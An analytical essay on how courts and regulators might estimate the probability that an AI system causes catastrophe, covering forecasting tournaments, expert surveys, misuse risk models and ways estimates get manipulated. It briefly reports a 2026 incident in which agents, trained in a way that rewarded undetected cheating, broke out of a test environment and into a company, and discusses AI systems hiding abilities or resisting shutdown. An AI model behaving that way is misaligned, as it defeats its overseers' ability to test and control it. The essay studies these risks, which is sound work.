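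*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, the Breakthrough Journal essay, argues that people should examine the actual pathways to a disaster, along with the assumptions and arithmetic behind any estimate. Its two authors have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of doom, and they admit that they have no special knowledge of AI.

The essay's main example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a security test, broke into a company that hosts AI models. The essay attributes the break-in to training and test conditions rather than machine rebellion. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, and the testers then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured test environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. That is a fair reason not to assume that commercial products will behave the same way. But a dangerous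 system would also run first in its developer's own test environment, so an estimate of the risk without safeguards has to take the incident into account.

### Tracing the pathways

In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did something close to what is called for in the essay by examining whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. According to Breakthrough Journal, they ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions might die. They thought an AI system might be able to cause extinction by secretly producing huge amounts of extremely potent greenhouse gases. A reasonable question raised in the essay is why an AI system that could take over that much industry couldn't also build more warheads.

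RAND couldn't rule out extinction from an engineered disease either, though even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 820,000 alive. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war are more tangible concerns to him than AI doom.

Even if it didn't cause extinction, a nuclear war that AI helped to start would kill far more than 50 people, the threshold for a catastrophe in some laws. RAND's study also shows the limits of pathway analysis, because it describes what would have to happen but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

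### Tournaments and surveys

The most elaborate attempt to collect probabilities was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*).

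The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the specialists gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. If a court had asked whether the probability was above 10%, at least a quarter of the specialists would have said yes, and at least three-quarters of the superforecasters would have said no. The participants had months to argue and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

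By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. The specialists, who also gave higher estimates of extinction, were closer on that question, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions because both had expected too much from clean energy technology. Individual forecasters did no better than if they had assumed that nothing would change. The institute found no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so a court can't use these results to decide which group to believe.

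Surveys reach more people but require less thought from each. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts about a five-year period and a scenario with sensible precautions, which is closer to what the rule requires. But none of these exercises asked about a particular system.

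### Forecasts that someone could check

Biological misuse is a rare case in which experts' forecasts can be compared with an experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if large language models (LLMs) could match a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments.

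Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. Having underestimated AI so badly, the participants might also have underestimated the danger, but a laboratory trial later that year suggested they had overestimated it.

The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use LLMs, some with their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the results with forecasts that 77 people made beforehand. The table shows the percentage of novices who completed all three core tasks.

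| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. With so few, the true success rate with LLMs could have been as high as about 13%, so LLMs may still have helped. But the trial shows that 27% was far too high for the models of mid-2025. Newer models may help more.

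Before the trial, the middle half of the forecasts of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. After the forecasters had seen the result and one another's forecasts, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and the range became much narrower. Some forecasters may have just copied others, but the change is still a good sign that experts respond to evidence when they can get it.

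A risk of 1.5% a year adds up to about 14% over ten years. That total includes epidemics unrelated to AI, such as those caused by ordinary laboratory leaks, but the rule applies only to the share of the risk that comes from one AI system.

### What goes into a misuse model

Risk modellers try to replace one big guess with several smaller ones. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four quantities:

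> expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step of an attack, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. The researchers first estimated these quantities for attackers without AI help, using case studies and reports about real attacks. They then asked nine security experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task on a standard hacking test. The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and answered again. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combined random draws from all the ranges.

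The human experts covered only ransomware attacks on small companies, since a full set of answers can take weeks or months. For the other models, the researchers used an LLM that played five different security experts. In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss. But where the researchers could compare the two methods, the human experts predicted a much larger increase than the LLM did, sometimes more than ten times as large. One human expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure for unaided ones, apparently because the expert had ignored the starting value.

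In the human experts' results, a few extreme cases pulled the average above the middle half of the simulated outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. A court also couldn't determine the probability of a catastrophe from an expected loss.

Estimates of a single step can fall in a much narrower range. In an earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts started from a 25% chance that an attacker without AI would create working malware. They raised it to 30–35% with the LLMs of the time, and to 40–65% with a future LLM that could solve every task on the hacking test.

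*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened, while cyber experts can consult decades of records of software flaws and break-ins. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate the added danger if an AI system enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. If that figure counts only the added deaths, the average epidemic in the model kills about 2 million people. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar middle estimates, but all were very uncertain.

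Some of the inputs are little more than placeholders. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) takes an LLM's instructions for making a biological weapon, estimates the chance of success at each step by comparing it with similar steps, and simulates many attempts. It assumes 30 attempts a year, the number of mass murders in 2017, but very few mass murderers have ever tried to make a pathogen. If only three people a year would try, the cumulative score is ten times too high.

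When modellers multiply uncertain estimates, modest errors in each can produce a large error in the result. If each of four quantities is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the result is typically wrong by a factor of nine. If all four are too high by that factor, the result is too high by a factor of 81. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, warn that most current models assume independence with little justification. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so the two abilities are probably not independent.

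Their paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom thought that many current models give only a lower bound, because they leave out scenarios that nobody has modelled. Under the 10% rule, a lower bound would be useful only to the government, because it can show that a system is over the threshold but not that it is under. If a sound model put the risk from biological attacks alone at 12%, the system would be over the threshold whatever else it could do. A result of 4% wouldn't clear the system, because other scenarios could bring the total above 10%.

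Jackson and colleagues also note that, unlike flood modellers, AI modellers have no records of past catastrophes to check their predictions against. They suggest building several models and comparing them. Two models might give very different estimates of the total risk but still identify the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most. That would help a regulator decide what to require from a company, but not whether the company's product was a weapon of mass destruction.

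### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a regulator could run the same AI system through n independent trials. If the chance of a catastrophe in each were 10%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.9ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 29 trials, so 29 trials without a catastrophe would rule out a 10% risk with 95% confidence. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials, and ruling out Russell's 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million.

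Developers have released far more than 29 AI models without a catastrophe, but those releases aren't trials of this kind. Each new model differs from the last and is usually more capable. Models also share training methods and safeguards, so a single flaw could affect many of them at once. A trial also has to last as long as the rule's period. If that is ten years, no leading chatbot has completed one, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody could record a failed trial.

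A regulator can learn more by testing parts of the system. In the earlier biology example, ten groups attempted an attack, and a public model stayed just below the 10% threshold if its safeguards let 5% of attempts through. If testers made 59 independent attempts to get past the safeguards and all failed, they could be 95% confident that the safeguards would let through fewer than 5% of such attempts. But real attackers' attempts aren't independent, because one who finds a way through can tell the others.

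### How often the rule would misfire

If estimates are unreliable, the 10% rule will cause false alarms, where a system below the threshold is classified as a weapon of mass destruction, and misses, where a system above it is not. How often this happens depends on the size of the typical error.

Suppose that about two-thirds of estimates fall between a tenth of the true risk and ten times the true risk, so that a tenfold error is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. A system with a true risk of 1% gets an estimate above 10% only if the estimate is more than ten times too high, which happens about 16% of the time. If one standard deviation is instead about a threefold error, an estimate above 10% is at least two standard deviations too high, which happens about 2% of the time.

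| True risk | Estimates above 10%, if typically wrong by a factor of ten | Estimates above 10%, if typically wrong by a factor of about three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | almost none |
| 1% | 16% | 2% |
| 5% | 38% | 27% |
| 20% | 62% | 73% |
| 50% | 76% | 92% |

False alarms could easily outnumber correct classifications, because there are probably many more safe systems than dangerous ones. If 95 systems have a true risk of 1% and five have a true risk of 20%, tenfold errors in the risk estimates would lead the government to classify about 18 systems as weapons of mass destruction, 15 of them wrongly, and to miss two of the five dangerous ones. With threefold errors, it would classify about six systems, two of them wrongly.

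A single expert's estimate may typically be off by more than a factor of ten. The middle half of the AI specialists' estimates in the 2022 tournament ran from 0.25% to 12%. If the group was right on average, a typical error of about 18-fold would produce that spread. Combining nine experts' estimates would shrink an 18-fold error to less than threefold if their mistakes were independent, and in the tournament the group's median was more accurate than individual forecasters usually were. But as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, forecasters may share biases, and averaging doesn't remove those.

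Prosecutors could reduce false alarms by requiring an estimate well above 10%, but this quickly becomes impossible if estimates are typically off by a factor of ten. To keep the false alarm rate at about 2% for systems whose true probability of catastrophe is 1%, they would have to require an estimate of 100%.

### Fifty years of reactor estimates

Nuclear engineers also started with guesses about the risk of accidents. A 1957 study for the US Atomic Energy Commission reported that experts put the chance of a major accident at a large reactor between one in 100,000 and one in a billion a year, a 10,000-fold range.

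The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 replaced those guesses with a calculation. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees, which work back from an accident to the failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forward from a fault such as a broken pipe. The study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study doubted that anyone could list all the ways a reactor might fail. In March 1975, at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the cables of several safety systems at once. An official review in 1978, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, praised the study's method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary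 in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

Since Three Mile Island, one reactor at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima have also melted down. That makes five reactors in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or 1 in 4,000, which is five times the 1975 estimate. Counting Fukushima as one accident lowers the ratio to about three. This is arguably fairer, because a single tsunami cut the power to all three reactors. The comparison is rough, because the study covered two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. The United States has had only one such accident in a large commercial reactor, too few to give a reliable rate.

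An estimate that is off by a factor of three to five is respectable for such a difficult calculation, and far better than the guesses of 1957. AI modellers have no comparable failure data, so their estimates are probably less accurate.

The 1975 study was more useful for identifying weak points. It found that small leaks and human mistakes mattered more than the huge pipe break that regulators had worried about most. The accident at Three Mile Island involved both a small leak and operators who misunderstood it.

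### Deciding without a number

Defenders of estimates reply that officials who refuse to give a number still have to judge the risk. On the illustrative costs used earlier, the break-even probability for a catastrophe that would kill a million people was 17.6%. An official who weighs costs and benefits and leaves alone a system that could cause such a catastrophe is acting as though the risk is below that figure.

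Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticise estimates of existential risk (x-risk), make a judgement about it themselves when they say that restrictions on AI development are not only unnecessary but "likely to increase x-risk". A reader commented on their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible. The reader agreed, but added that the policies should also work if the risk is high. A duty to report serious incidents would probably meet both conditions, but a ban on possession would do a lot of harm if the risk were negligible.

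Another reader objected that the estimate depends on which safeguards are assumed. People can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such natural starting point, because companies make their products controllable as part of ordinary development. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, but that goes too far, since the statute would have to specify the safeguards anyway.

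The best defense of the 10% rule is that a court doesn't need a precise figure. A researcher quoted in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter would start by working out which probabilities would change the decision. If every plausible estimate is below 10%, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 0.01% or 1%. This approach works well for a system whose true risk is 0.1%, which would get an estimate above 10% only about 2% of the time, even if estimates were typically off by a factor of ten. It fails when plausible estimates fall on both sides of 10%, as they did among the AI specialists in the tournament. Those cases are likely to include the most advanced systems, which the rule is meant to cover.

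### Misuse and loss of control

Estimates of misuse are better grounded than estimates of loss of control, partly because terrorists and hackers existed before AI. Jackson and colleagues note that cyber modellers have a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, but that no such catalogue exists for loss of control and no past event closely resembles it.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. They broadly agreed that AI systems at the time couldn't cause it, and Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report reached the same conclusion about newer systems. To escape human control permanently, a system would need to be much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown, among other things. If a system clearly lacks an ability that every path to catastrophe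 requires, a regulator can place it below 10% without estimating anything else. But it is hard to be sure that the system lacks the ability and isn't concealing it.

Once systems have those abilities, the estimates become very uncertain. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, multiplied a chain of uncertain probabilities and got a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but he stressed that the uncertainty covered several orders of magnitude and that averages can mislead. If a regulator's median estimate is 1%, with a typical error of a factor of ten, a few very high possibilities pull the average up to about 8%, so a statute would again have to specify which figure counts.

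Some researchers assess risk without estimating probabilities. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses a method that maps who is supposed to control a system and looks for ways that control could fail, such as an order to stop that arrives too late. This can reveal weaknesses in a company's procedures, but it doesn't produce a probability to compare with the 10% threshold. The Singapore document suggests a partial alternative, estimating how often each method of controlling an AI system would succeed.

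Near misses could eventually supply some of the missing data. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began grading reactor incidents by how close each had come to damaging the core. An AI regulator could do the same with cases like the Hugging Face break-in and learn how often agents get out of their test environments. It would still have to guess how likely an escaped agent is to kill millions of people, and an error in that guess could easily distort the final estimate more than the incident data had improved it.

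## How estimates can be pushed up or down, and what would guard against it

Honest experts can be wrong about the risk of an AI catastrophe by a factor of ten. People with something to gain can push an estimate further, and they rarely have to lie. Critics of the 10% rule worry mostly about inflated estimates, because overstating a 1% risk tenfold would be enough to have a product treated as a weapon of mass destruction. But a developer whose system has a true risk of 12% has just as much reason to seek an estimate of 9%, which would put the system below the threshold.

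### Stretching the definition of harm

The easiest way to raise a probability is to count more outcomes as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT and Queensland study, shows how much the definition matters. In late 2025, its experts answered three rounds of questions about 24 kinds of AI risk, and could read one another's reasons and revise their answers between rounds. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions.

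The scale covered ten kinds of harm, and an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, but also if it cost more than $100 billion, ended privacy worldwide or left people unable to tell what was true. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with Queensland, told the experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so adding another kind of harm to the list can raise the probability of catastrophe but never lower it. Because the experts gave one figure for all ten kinds together, readers can't tell from the results how likely the experts thought a million deaths was.

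The items on the list also differ greatly in size. At $14.2 million per statistical life, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, so the test of a million deaths requires about 142 times as much harm as the financial test. The researchers first set the financial test at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot with six experts, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They also warn that their 10% line is "not an objective threshold" and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it.

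False or misleading information scored 12.8%, with a margin of error from 8.9% to 18.1%. The category includes systems that spread falsehoods inadvertently, which every popular chatbot does. If a 10% rule used this definition of catastrophe, a chatbot with a billion users would reach $100 billion in losses in five years if its bad advice cost each user $20 a year. Unemployment and environmental harm stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed sensible precautions. "Competitive dynamics", the race between developers and between states, scored 16.6%, but the rule couldn't apply to it because a race isn't an AI system.

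One expert asked whether the survey wanted the total harm or the harm compared with a world without AI. The example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and perhaps dozens or hundreds die each year. But the alternative may be an expensive blood test that the same patients would never get. A regulator who counted every death would reach a much higher figure than one who subtracted the deaths that would have happened anyway.

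The survey is still useful for ranking risks, as intended, but its numbers can mislead when others use them for something else. For example, the one-in-five figure that Axios reported also includes purely financial disasters. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls a 10% chance over five years "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks, but the frameworks it cites for this are guidelines for dams, which are mainly concerned with deaths.

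Forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, while the highest figure in the MIT and Queensland study is 21.5%. Part of that gap comes from asking different people, but a legislator could still move an estimate across the 10% line by choosing which definition to copy. A statute could prevent most of this by counting only deaths and serious injuries and, as California's SB 53 does, requiring them to come from a single incident.

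### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found an even larger effect from the format of the question. In its survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100, and a 2% chance that AI would cause it. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

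The number format and the examples changed at the same time, so it isn't clear which one affected the answers. People may treat percentages as a scale from 1 to 99 and feel that 1% already means "almost impossible", or the lightning example may have lowered their answers. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested separating the two effects by giving one group examples of rare events as percentages and another group examples of common events as odds.

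An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, because most of them already had views, and among superforecasters, because they are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change estimates by a factor of 600, and a factor of 60 is enough to turn 10% into 0.17%.

The 10% rule would make this worse by giving every assessor a starting number that pulls estimates toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A regulator can't hide a threshold set by statute, but it could ask for every estimate in both formats and make assessors explain any difference.

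### Stories and diagrams

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, though every extra detail makes it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and the typical answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The typical answer was 0.47%, even though the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

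An assessor could make the same mistake after reading about an AI system that tricks a laboratory into making a virus, and give that story a higher probability than "an epidemic caused by AI". To prevent this, the panel estimates the probability of the general event first and may not give any single story a higher one.

Probability neglect is a different problem, in which people react to how bad an outcome is and hardly at all to how likely it is, as they did in the electric shock experiment. A probability threshold only partly corrects for this, because a frightened assessor can still give too high an estimate.

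Detail can also push an estimate down if it comes as a list of steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten things to go wrong, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of catastrophe is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, which is above the 10% threshold, so the system is a WMD. If the company's expert puts each step at 75%, the probability falls to 5.6%, which is below the threshold, and nobody could show in court that 80% is reasonable but 75% isn't.

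The government's expert can instead raise the estimate by listing separate pathways. Five independent pathways with a 2.5% chance each give a combined probability of 11.9%, and a sixth would bring it to 14.1%. Whoever draws the diagram therefore has a good deal of control over the answer, so the two sides should have to agree on the diagram before anyone enters numbers.

### Who answers, and how to combine the answers

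A government that wanted a high estimate could recruit forecasters from groups where worry about AI is common. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of one such group, the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). These figures don't show that the remaining experts were wrong.

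In the MIT and Queensland study, people rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, and those who study a danger may worry about it more than others do. Only 163 of the 826 experts invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey.

The rule for combining answers can matter as much as the choice of experts. If estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, each assessor has a 16% chance of putting a system with a true risk of 1% above the line. With five independent assessors, any one of whom can trigger the classification, the chance of a false alarm is

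> 1 − 0.84⁵ = 58%

The table compares this with other rules, and shows how often each would catch a system with a true risk of 20%.

| Who has to put the system above 10% | False alarm (true risk 1%) | Correct classification (true risk 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| A single assessor | 16% | 62% |
| Any one of five | 58% | 99% |
| At least three of five | 3% | 72% |
| All five | 0.01% | 9% |

A majority of five assessors does better than a single assessor in both columns, though the advantage shrinks if the assessors tend to make the same mistakes. A company could exploit the method in the last row by commissioning five private estimates and publishing only the lowest. Even if its system had a true risk of 20%, there would be a 91% chance that at least one estimate fell below the threshold.

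If the legal test used the mean of the assessors' estimates, one determined pessimist could get a system classified as a weapon of mass destruction. For example, if four assessors say 1% and a fifth says 50%, the mean is 10.8%, which is above the 10% threshold, while the median is 1%. The MIT and Queensland researchers report means.

Combining risks can also mislead. The chance of at least one catastrophe from the 24 risks in the study depends on how much they overlap. It would be 21.5%, the highest single figure, if they overlapped completely, and at least 89% if they were independent. The researchers didn't ask the experts for this number, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from their results.

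### The one per cent doctrine and the Iraq inquiries

The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that in November 2001 US vice-president Dick Cheney set out a rule for responding to terrorism, after officials told him that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

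Nobody has to inflate an estimate under a 1% doctrine, because almost any frightening scenario can be given a 1% probability. The decision then depends almost entirely on the size of the harm, as it does under the test in *Dennis v. United States*. A 10% threshold is harder to reach, which is its main attraction here, but it also gives officials who want to act a reason to inflate the estimate.

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies said with high confidence that Iraq had active weapons programmes. They were not reporting a small chance that mattered because the harm would be so great. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraqi WMD. It found no case in which political pressure made analysts change a judgement, but it said they worked in an atmosphere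 that discouraged doubt. Its remit did not cover how politicians used the intelligence.

The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that analysts working on Iraq had built new judgements on older ones without carrying over the uncertainty, which it called layering. If a conclusion depends on three independent judgements, each with an 80% chance of being right, it has only about a 51% chance. The agencies' secret report included some dissent, such as the State Department intelligence bureau's doubt that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The public version left out much of the doubt, and the committee criticised the agencies for it.

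An AI agency could overstate the probability of catastrophe without anyone ordering it to. One team might judge that a model can probably plan an attack. A second team might treat that as certain and judge that it would probably get past the safeguards, and a minister might then announce the result as fact.

### Pressure to report a low number

Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

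Evidence for a higher figure was available. A range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials treated the need for safety as evidence of it, replying that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

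NASA flew the space shuttle 135 times and lost two shuttles. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, as NASA's managers estimated, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' estimate. They may have wanted to reassure the government that paid for the programme, or they may have believed the estimate because they barely talked to their engineers. A law against lying would not prevent the second problem, because the managers would have believed what they said.

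An AI developer would be under more pressure than NASA was. Let V be the value of a product that the company would lose by reporting 10%, q the chance that someone catches a false report, and F the penalty. A company that cares only about money will understate the risk if

> V > q × F

If a product is worth $50 billion to a company and the chance of getting caught understating its risk is 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $1 trillion to deter the company. No company could pay that, so fines alone won't work. Prison for executives might, but prosecutors would have to prove that an estimate of 9%, just under the 10% threshold, was a lie and not an opinion. The company could also get to 9% lawfully, by running fewer tests or making optimistic assumptions about its safeguards.

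A regulator might notice that the industry reported many estimates between 8% and 10% but hardly any between 10% and 12%. That would probably mean some companies were lowering their estimates to avoid the 10% threshold. The pattern would justify an audit, though it wouldn't show which companies had cheated.

Candid employees such as Hubinger might stop giving numbers. If possessing a system above the threshold were a crime and an engineer's emailed estimate of 12% were evidence of knowledge, the company's lawyers would tell staff not to write such emails. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that decision-makers rely on implicit forecasts anyway. Neither colleagues nor regulators could check those implicit forecasts.

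NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots offers a partial model. Pilots have used it since the 1970s to report their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish them unless they involve an accident or a crime. An AI law could similarly protect good-faith estimates and penalize only people who hide test results. The protection would have to cover former employees too, or companies could silence them when they leave.

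### Whether warnings help the companies

Some critics think that AI companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Strict licensing would cost these companies money but might put a small rival out of business. Saying that a product could end the world may also make it seem worth investing in.

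Hinton replied on social media that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat, which doesn't fit the theory. The MIT and Queensland study doesn't fit it either. Among its experts who named a type of employer, only nine, about 4%, said they worked for a frontier AI company, while 45% worked at universities. Academics don't sell the models, though they can have interests of their own, since alarming findings may attract grants.

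Both sides may be right about different statements. A warning about AI in general does a company little harm and may help it, but a company that warns about its own product could lose the product. Under the 10% rule, a self-interested company would give high estimates for the whole field and for its competitors' systems, and low ones for its own. An honest company could give similar estimates, because today's models probably are safer than tomorrow's. Since the pattern alone can't show which companies are sincere, a regulator would do better to ignore general warnings and ask for evidence about the system it is assessing.

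### What would guard against manipulation

Having an independent panel make the estimate, instead of the company or the prosecutor, would address the most obvious conflict of interest. The way the panel is paid could create another. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with top ratings collapsed. AI developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an official could choose panel members by lot from a list, though someone would still have to decide who is on it. Much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies, and the panel would depend on the developer for access to the model.

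If the panel publishes its reasoning, outsiders can see which harms it counted, how it worded the questions and who disagreed. The MIT and Queensland researchers released their data and an example of how a language model summarized the experts' comments for the next round. Readers can judge whether that summary was slanted. A panel on biological weapons couldn't be as open, because a convincing account of how an attack would work might help someone carry it out. Reviewers with security clearances could read the secret parts, but the public would have to trust those reviewers.

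Before anyone sees an estimate, the statute should also fix the wording of the questions, the number of assessors and the rule for combining their answers. Using the median of five assessors' estimates would be reasonable. It would stop both sides from choosing an expert who favors them, and a single extreme answer would have little effect, but it wouldn't help if all five shared the same bias.

A stated confidence level would have exposed some of the weakness in the Iraq judgements, provided that analysts carried their doubts forward from one step to the next. But requiring high confidence would raise the threshold in practice. A panel whose estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three would have to estimate the risk at about 30% to be 84% confident that the true risk is above 10%. The confidence level is also a judgement, and the agencies that got Iraq wrong had high confidence.

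Scoring assessors on their past forecasts would give them a reason to be careful. Under the Brier score, a common method, someone who gives an event the probability f scores (1 − f)² if it happens and f² if it doesn't, and lower is better. If she really believes the probability is p, her expected score is

> p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f² = p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an assessor does best on average by reporting exactly what she believes, but the penalty for a small lie is tiny. If she believes 12% and reports 9%, she adds 0.0009 to an expected score of about 0.106. Scoring would identify assessors who are often badly wrong, but it would hardly discourage anyone from shifting an estimate slightly to cross the 10% threshold.

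Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on existential risk forecasts is slow and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find. They suggest also scoring people on "intersubjective" measures, such as how well they predict one another's forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, those who did this best gave lower estimates of the probability of extinction. Their skill may be a sign of good judgement, but it doesn't show that their own forecasts are accurate. A regulator could also score assessors on questions that resolve within months, such as whether anyone will break a new model's safeguards in its first 30 days.

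An appeal can correct a miscalculation or a misread definition. A fresh panel would also reduce false alarms. If each panel had a 16% chance of wrongly classifying a system with a 1% risk, two in a row would do so only 2.6% of the time. But if only companies could appeal, any new errors would favour them. A system with a true risk of 20% would have a 62% chance of being classified by the first panel, but only a 38% chance of still being classified after the second. Letting outsiders challenge a clearance would offset this bias but lead to more litigation, and the statute would have to say whether the system may run while the case continues.

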